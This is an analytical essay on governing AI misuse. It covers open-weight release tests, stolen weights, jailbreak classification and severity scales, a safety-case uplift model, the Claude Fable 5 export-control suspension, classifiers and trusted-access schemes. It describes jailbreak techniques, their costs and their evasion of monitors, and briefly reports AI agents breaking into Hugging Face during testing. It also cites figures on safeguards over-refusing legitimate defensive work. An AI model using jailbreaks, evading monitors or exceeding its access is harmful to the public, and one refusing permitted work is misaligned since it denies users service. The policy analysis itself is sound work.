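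Tse and colleagues also conclude that a developer should pass a stricter test before publishing a model's parameters than before offering the same model as a service. They argue that a closed model can acceptably be somewhat more dangerous because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk, while an open-weight model has to be safe enough without them. An open-weight developer helped write this recommendation, even though it would restrict the developer's own releases.

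It is less clear what such a test should compare. Publishing an open-weight model seems to add little risk if it is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download, and Reflection followed this reasoning when it compared its Beam model with Kimi K3. But a developer also needs a fixed limit that does not rise with each release, because small increases add up. If each release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the one before, the tenth could be 63% more dangerous than the original model (1.05^10 = 1.63).

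The US government reportedly hasn't imposed such a test. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk cover certain closed models but no open-weight ones so far. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent evaluators had checked the risks.

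### Hardware, skill and the benefits of openness

Anyone can download a leading open-weight model, but few people can run one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These would probably cost more than a million dollars to buy, though far less to rent for a day. Tse and colleagues conclude that the largest models mainly help attackers with plenty of money and expertise.

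Smaller models are much easier to run. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have. It is also much weaker, so the lag for someone at home is longer than the four months Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight models.

People without the hardware can pay a company to run a large model for them. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models. Cost is therefore not a major obstacle, but customers of these companies have accounts, as they do with closed models. Governments could restore some of the enforcement lost through open release by requiring the companies to monitor misuse and keep logs.

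Open-weight models also help defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept the evidence private. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, cited such defensive uses when they urged policymakers not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

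Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since one skilled team defended itself well with an open-weight model, but most hospitals don't have such a team.

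### Whom withholding a model delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this disagreement mathematically. A developer must decide whether to publish an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. They might buy access through a reseller, steal the weights or wait for another company's release.

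Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment, however long it has already been looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of still having none after t years is:

e^(−λt)

His illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. All of them would have had the model if the developer had published it at the start, so publishing gives access to a larger share of defenders than of attackers who would otherwise have gone without.

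Commey also includes opportunists, people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble. Their λ is close to zero, so nearly all of them gain access only if the developer publishes the model. They are also the people account bans are most likely to stop.

He then compares four policies. The developer can keep the model under control, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. With his baseline numbers, early access for defenders comes out best, slightly ahead of publishing with safeguards. He also tried 2,048 combinations of numbers:

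| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep under control | 18.3% |
| Publish with hardly any safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey notes that these shares aren't probabilities, because he chose the ranges himself and nobody has measured the underlying quantities. Control was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. It was best in 2.5% of combinations when the amount of opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest.

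Some of the assumptions favour publication. In the baseline, safeguards on an open-weight model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, which is optimistic if an opportunist can easily download an altered copy. The baseline also sets the lasting damage from publishing with safeguards at 0.38, compared with about 0.67 for the harm over time from ordinary misuse that the safeguards fail to deter. These values may be reasonable for fraud and routine hacking, but a pandemic would do far more lasting damage than ordinary misuse, and a high enough value for lasting damage would make control the best policy.

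The model also treats the speed at which attackers find substitutes as fixed, but that speed depends partly on what other developers publish. If every developer publishes because it expects attackers to have a substitute soon anyway, those releases will help attackers find one sooner.

### Whether restriction drives misuse out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models leaves the many countries that can't train leading models dependent on a few foreign companies. He also argues that some people will turn to informal channels or to providers with less oversight if they have no approved alternative. Restriction could then leave authorities knowing less about how people use AI without reducing the risk by much.

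As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions. But an office worker who pastes a report into an unapproved chatbot is not much like someone planning an attack, and the chatbot's provider can still log what the worker types. The evidence also doesn't show how many people gave up when they met a restriction, which matters just as much to whether the restriction works.

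Gomes proposes moving some of the control into hardware. Chips could record large training runs, prove which software they were running, or limit the computing power available to work without such proof. He would combine this with testing before release, legal liability and an international institution that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

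Such chips might eventually reach even people who run models alone at home, whom takedowns and product liability don't affect. But those people could keep using older chips, and Gomes recognises that existing hardware is a problem. Governments would also have to decide how much computers should report about their users. A system that recorded only very large computing jobs would protect privacy better, but would miss someone asking a small model for help.

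### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without an account, as if the developer had published it. The external filters and monitors stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can alter any safeguards built into the model. The thief also gets the developer's latest model without waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It also cited security assessments that warned of significant risks from Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers. In a December 2026 story carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

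RAND's third security level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth is meant to stop standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth is meant to stop their highest-priority operations. If the Financial Times is right, a determined state could probably steal either company's best model.

States are also the thieves the law is least able to punish. An intelligence service has the chips to run a very large model and the staff to adapt it. It would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer might keep banning the service's accounts without knowing that the service no longer needed them. The service could also use its own copy without revealing its problems to the developer, whereas the Yemeni cell revealed its problems after its failed rocket test.

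The damage from a stolen model spreads much further if someone publishes the weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. That model was far less capable than today's. If the weights of a leading closed model leaked in the same way, anyone with enough hardware could run it, including people the developer had banned.

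A stolen model becomes outdated as the developer releases better ones, so a thief who wants the most capable model has to steal again. This limits the damage from hacking, because defenders can use newer models to fix the flaws that the stolen one finds. It limits the damage much less if the stolen model can already explain how to make a biological weapon, because the instructions will work just as well after a better model comes out.

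## How developers and governments judge whether a jailbreak is acceptable

A developer that keeps its model's weights secure can still put safeguards between users and the model, but no leading developer promises that they will stop every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any AI model fully robust is "probably impossible". If some jailbreaks are inevitable, developers have to decide which ones they can tolerate, and governments when to intervene.

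### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they let a user do. It designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls these extra refusals a safety margin. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

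Narrow jailbreaks are less worrying than universal ones, partly because an attacker often needs several kinds of help. Suppose he needs five, and has a 30% chance of finding a separate narrow jailbreak for each before he gives up. If those chances are independent, only about one attacker in 400 finds all five (0.3^5 = 0.0024). Someone looking for a universal jailbreak has to succeed only once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a company that refused to release a model until it had none might never release one.

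The case for tolerance is weaker when the attacker lacks only one thing. A trained biologist stuck on a single step needs only a jailbreak that works for that step. The five chances also aren't really independent, because someone who is good at finding one jailbreak will probably be good at finding the next.

Researchers don't agree on exactly what makes a jailbreak universal. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to change any question so that the model answers it as if it had no safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, requires a universal jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking.

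FAR.AI used its looser definition to compare four models in July 2026. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried every attack on each model.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
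|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI used only known techniques, so the zeros don't prove that the last two models had no universal jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

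Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the test was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Severity does vary, so a count of jailbreaks is a poor guide to how much harm each could do. But a jailbreak that works on three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain is hard to dismiss as narrow.

### From hours of testing to expected harm

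Clymer and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, show how a developer could estimate the harm that remains when its safeguards are imperfect. They write a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer has to show that the expected harm stays below some threshold, such as a number of deaths a year.

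They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer starts by paying skilled red-teamers to try to get its model to answer a set of harmful requests. For each tester, it records how many requests the model has answered after a given number of hours of trying to evade the safeguards. The testers can begin with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often couldn't do, so the test should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

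An "uplift model" then turns these hours into harm. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. If an unprotected model would let a novice make Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If it takes a further E(r) days to get those requests past the safeguards, then:

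p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here p is the chance of success after a given time. In this equation, safeguards make the novice work longer for the same chance of success, but don't make any single answer less useful. They prevent harm only if he gives up before succeeding.

The paper leaves most of the inputs to experts, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting each answer past the safeguards takes two hours, that adds 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. At a detection rate of 5%, he also loses five accounts, and replacing them at eight hours each adds another five days.

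Suppose also that 50 novices make an attempt each year, and that those who get all their answers have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack.

| Access to the model | Days needed | Novices willing to continue that long | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Safeguards without bans | 45 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Safeguards and bans | 50 | 10% | 0.5 |

If 0.2 attacks a year would happen without the model, the protected model adds 0.3 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that setting such thresholds would let companies make more transparent release decisions.

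Bans account for only five of the 30 extra days in this example. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer leaves the red-teamers' accounts open so that they spend their time looking for jailbreaks instead of opening new accounts. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how long the penalty should be, and experts adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the team can't use.

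That adjustment could matter more than the test. If a reseller can replace an account in one hour instead of eight, the five bans delay the novice by less than a day, and the last row of the table nearly matches the row above it.

The imaginary developer also reports the worst offenders to the police, but the equation has no term for arrest. Leaving it out is cautious, since any arrest would make the real risk lower than the estimate. It also prevents the developer from using the prospect of prosecution to excuse weak safeguards.

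### How long a universal jailbreak can stay open

The estimate can suddenly become outdated if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by having all the safeguards fail at once. Successful attacks became more common only gradually, because each attempt took a long time, and three months passed before the risk exceeded the threshold. The developer allows itself one month to improve its safeguards or restrict access, so in the simulation it acts in time. It could therefore know about a universal jailbreak for several weeks and still meet its own standard.

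Whether a jailbreak is acceptable depends on how quickly someone could use it to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too long for a universal jailbreak to remain usable if it let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Their simulation assumes that publishing the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes headlines.

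The method works poorly for harms that need few requests, as they also acknowledge. In the example above, someone who needs only three answers spends six hours evading the safeguards and, on average, about one more hour replacing accounts. A day's work would deter few people who are serious about an attack.

The developer has to learn about new jailbreaks too. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying people to report them, and buying them on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay. FAR.AI found jailbreaks for $58 and $278, far less than the $30,000 a novice might spend. It had spent $14,200 on Fable 5 without finding one, but that is still less than half of the novice's budget, though most novices wouldn't have FAR.AI's tools or experience.

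Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody knows how many novices attempt mass murder each year or how soon they give up, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose guesses that favour release. But a written guess is easier to challenge than an unexplained judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

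The US government had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak when it faced one in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

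The government was worried that people could use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article relaying POLITICO's reporting, says officials had asked for a recall and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused.

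Anthropic thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify this. It said the government's letter gave no details of the concern and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of red-teaming before the release had not found a universal jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but warned that applying the standard used in this case to every developer would halt nearly all new model releases.

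Most of these details come from Anthropic, which was losing business while the model was offline. The government's caution is also easier to understand because officials could not yet rule out that a bypass with minor results in its first few days would produce worse ones as more people tried it. But a rule about nationality was an odd remedy, since an American could have used the jailbreak just as easily as a foreigner.

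According to POLITICO, both sides eventually agreed that the government had no clear tools for assessing such incidents. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

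Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly even of the old safeguards, which had led to the suspension.

Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, makes Fable 5 block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. Many users had already found the safeguards too broad.

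Suppose programmers send a million requests a day, ten of which use the jailbreak, and the new classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand. It would stop about ten jailbreak attempts and a thousand legitimate requests. If other models give those ten people the same answers, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the classifier would prevent very little harm in return for the thousand wrongful refusals.

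### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale that companies and governments could use to discuss jailbreaks. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model produces expert-level work or makes experts much faster | Existing tools can do the same |
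| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works for a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little effort or skill to turn into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

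Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 however it would score on the other factors. Reviewers can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if it is worse in combination with another, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have produced a substantial capability gain. A jailbreak that did the same today would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the same output would give an attacker nothing new.

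The same substitution argument applies to bans and open-weight models, and it makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But it can let developers point to one another's weaknesses to excuse their own. If Grok 4.5 counts as an existing tool because anyone can jailbreak it for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same help gets a low score. Once two companies have the same weakness, the scale gives neither much reason to be the first to fix it.

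Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have started at CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, so that rating is not independent evidence that Anthropic was right. A government official could also accept the scale and still disagree about how much capability the jailbreak added.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, released a similar framework for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says that the framework scores four qualities, nearly identical to those in the earlier one, from zero to three, and that capability gain limits how high or low the combined rating can be. As with the earlier framework, a jailbreak's rating can change as other tools improve. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on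 the framework before then.

### Whether anyone could catch the user

Anthropic's scale doesn't require raters to consider whether the person behind a jailbreak could be caught or punished. Its four scores are the same whether the likely user is a teenager within reach of the local police or an intelligence officer in Moscow. The Forum's framework has no separate score for this either.

That is mostly sensible for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, because the developer can't know who will use a technique once it is public. The rule against lowering a score also prevents a company from dismissing a severe jailbreak on the grounds that it expects to ban the people who use it. This is useful because banned users have often returned within days.

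But some jailbreaks are much easier to detect than others. Suppose two have the same four scores, but monitors detect half of the harmful requests that use the first and only 1% of those that use the second. If someone makes ten requests and each is detected or missed independently, the company has a 99.9% chance of noticing him if he uses the first jailbreak and about a 10% chance if he uses the second. The company might reasonably leave the first open briefly while it works on a careful fix. The second is much more dangerous because it usually evades the monitors that are supposed to trigger a ban.

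Ease of weaponization captures some of this difference, since an attacker who needs many retries gives monitors more chances to notice. Reviewers could also use their discretion to raise the level of a jailbreak that monitors can't detect. A separate score for detectability would make them consider this for every jailbreak. The developer would probably have to keep that score private, because publishing it would show attackers which jailbreaks were hardest to detect.

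Greenblatt and Shlegeris rely on punishment as well as detection when they argue that a company can tolerate jailbreaks. But Clymer and colleagues count a ban only as time the misuser loses, and Anthropic's scale doesn't count bans at all. Anyone who cites enforcement as a reason to accept a jailbreak therefore has to justify that separately.

Anthropic does rely on enforcement elsewhere. It says it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to use monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It therefore requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, even though this has lost it some goodwill with them.

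### OpenAI's and Google's standards

OpenAI and Google also judge the remaining risk instead of requiring a model to resist every jailbreak. They and four other members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft) have published frameworks that treat advanced hacking as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Under these frameworks, a developer has to examine a model more closely or add safeguards when it reaches a certain level of capability.

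OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

Google DeepMind aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It can do this by showing that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, in which case no jailbreak matters much. If the model is capable enough, the company has to show that its safeguards control the risk.

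It is hard to tell which standard is stricter because neither gives a number. One company could release a model that the other would hold back, and both could say they had followed their rules. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in November 2026 both companies were still combining automated tests with human red-teaming, and that much of the industry's testing took place in-house.

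Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent test that the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent of one another, someone who made 20 would have about a 25% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 69% chance against Neon.

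Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from his failures, but some requests may never work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found these safeguards weaker under sustained pressure. Neither company's standard specifies an acceptable rate, so the results can't show whether the safeguards are good enough. They also don't show whether either company would have noticed the attacker before his twentieth attempt.

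OpenAI's framework prioritises capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Punishment comes too late to prevent an instantaneous harm and can't undo an irremediable one, so it makes most sense to demand strong safeguards beforehand in these cases.

OpenAI deals with persuasion outside this framework, partly by finding and disrupting influence operations. That seems reasonable, since exposing a campaign can still limit the damage. The harm from an intimate deepfake is much closer to instantaneous and irremediable, but it usually affects one person at a time, and OpenAI reserves the framework for harm on a far larger scale.

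## Controls that act before the harm

A classifier can block a request without anyone having to identify, reach or punish the user. An intelligence officer in Moscow gets the same refusal as a teenager in Florida, and the refusal works just as well on someone who expects to die in his attack. But the classifier has to detect the misuse before the model answers, whereas an investigator can take weeks.

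### Blocking requests as they arrive

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
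| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

The second group includes much of the daily work of security professionals. Companies pay penetration testers to try to break into their systems, and the testers ask for much the same help as criminals do. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and on whose authority, which may not be clear from the request. It plans to keep blocking requests in this group on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

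This caution hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its external safeguards on, and 2.0% with those safeguards removed, as they are for approved defenders. Nearly all the refusals in this test came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted professionals, completed 95.0%. These figures show how strict the ordinary safeguards are, but they don't measure how much useful work those safeguards prevent, because OpenAI chose the requests, which may not resemble what defenders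 usually ask.

### The bird flu researcher

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher had been using two of its weakest models to plan experiments on how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Viruses related to the one being studied have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Such experiments can help others recognise a dangerous strain that arises naturally, but they can also produce one.

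Anthropic's account controls had failed to keep out the scientist, who lived in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. He connected through US servers and registered with a private email service under a random username. But the classifiers limited him to Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says neither model can do expert-level biology.

Anthropic estimated that he got mostly clerical help from Claude, but the company couldn't see which other models he used. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models were then about four months behind the best closed ones, while Sonnet 4 was a year old. He could therefore probably have found an open-weight model that was more capable than Sonnet 4 and that nobody could stop him from using, though Epoch's index doesn't measure skill at virology.

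The approach also depends on the weakest models staying too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic gave its 2025 models lighter safeguards, meant mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because it had tested the models and found them well short of being able to help an expert do dangerous research. It says it cannot give that assurance about its newer models.

### Toxins that the classifier let through

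Two other scientists in unsupported countries worked on toxins with Claude and met little resistance. One built an atlas of venom molecules and software to design improved versions. He said he wanted to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme. He had Claude help write his quarterly progress reports and told it to describe some of the substances vaguely.

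Anthropic says its classifier was designed to let through work like this, in which experts were developing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that where nobody can reliably tell what a user intends, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

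Suppose 10,000 scientists send the same request and one of them wants to make a poison. A classifier that sees only the request has to block all of them or allow all of them, however accurate it is.

Asking scientists about their intentions might not help either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could answer every question honestly and still be helping to build a weapon.

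The instruction to keep the reports vague is more suspicious than the biology, and a person who read several of the reports might notice it. But scientists also hide details to protect unpublished discoveries. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, not for their work on toxins. If they had been in a supported country, it is unclear whether Anthropic would have had grounds to ban them.

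### What trusted access adds

Trusted access gives the company information that is missing from the request, and it ties the account to a person or institution before the company answers anything dangerous.

Suppose 9,500 of the 9,999 harmless scientists can prove who they are and what they work on, and the would-be poisoner has a 20% chance of passing the same check. If the company answers only verified users, it has an 80% chance of stopping him and turns away about 500 harmless scientists. Without the check, it could stop him only by turning away all 9,999.

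OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added more tiers. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. The table combines OpenAI's rules for Daybreak at the end of November with those for its biology programme.

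| Programme | Who can get in | What OpenAI asks about | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Identity and planned defensive work | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | The same, plus the organisation's security expertise | Specialised hacking models and fewer refusals on the newest general ones |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red customers with a separate approval | Whether they have the required security setup | OpenAI's newest hacking model |
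| Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations whose mission includes such research | Identity, authority to apply, and controls against misuse by staff | General models for approved research |

Individuals who want access to Daybreak must pass a government ID check and other identity checks run by the verification company Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The screening also uses signals such as the condition of the person's device. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, so someone who steals a member's password still can't get in without the device.

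Programs that use an API key don't log in this way, so OpenAI accepts their requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. The hacktivist who used stolen keys to attack European political parties could not have used keys restricted this way from his own computer. The rule gives less protection against an intruder who can send requests from inside the customer's network.

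OpenAI also passes some of the monitoring to its customers. An organisation in the biology programme must name a person to watch for misuse by insiders, and must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A 24-hour limit would be too slow for a three-hour intrusion, but it could be quick enough for a laboratory project that takes months. It also depends on the organisation being willing to report its own staff.

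Anthropic's arrangements are more piecemeal. Besides its Mythos 5 partnerships, Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offers possible exemptions to projects that trigger its biology classifiers. For a subscription plan described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company verifies the head of a university or nonprofit laboratory, who can then add the lab's other members. This saves time, but if Anthropic used the same method to grant access to dangerous capabilities, a careless professor could add a student who would misuse them.

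### Stolen identities, payment cards and records

Criminals have many stolen identities to choose from. In one case in Anthropic's September report, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took hundreds of thousands of national ID numbers and millions of payment card records from a single technology company. An ID number alone shouldn't pass a check that requires the document, but a criminal can forge the document or pay someone else to take the check, and an intelligence service can issue a genuine passport in a false name.

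Even an imperfect identity check makes it more expensive to replace a banned account. If a verified account costs $1,000 instead of $20, someone who loses five accounts while sending a hundred harmful queries spends $5,000 instead of $100. That could ruin a petty fraudster but would matter little to a state. The check also adds little cost for someone who needs only three answers, since he may need only one verified account.

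Payment checks are a cheaper way to trace users, because a bank normally knows who holds a card and police can ask the bank. They work on people who pay with their own cards. The first pool of accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba relied on virtual cards and disposable email addresses. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates ran a shop that sold stolen card records with the holders' personal details. When someone pays with a stolen card, the payment record leads police to the cardholder, who is another victim.

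Keeping records of what users ask can help investigators prevent harms that take a long time to prepare, though it doesn't stop anyone by itself. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention in Daybreak by default, and GPT-6 Cyber customers who have zero data retention must set up separate safety processing.

### Privacy and the people left out

Retained conversations and identity documents can leak, and the criminals in Anthropic's report steal this kind of data. People may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A security researcher who finds a flaw in her own government's surveillance software takes a risk if she has to submit her passport before asking an AI about it.

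Clifford suggests that companies could limit the loss of privacy by studying general patterns of misuse instead of having staff read individual conversations. This is a good way to learn that a kind of fraud is growing, but someone still has to look at particular conversations to find the fraudster.

A better answer is to ask for identification only when someone wants a dangerous capability. Most people use ChatGPT to write emails or fix spreadsheets, and OpenAI doesn't need to identify them for that. But the number of people asked for identification may grow as ordinary models improve. Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals on several older models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, they get the same treatment as everyone else unless their organisation has Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for.

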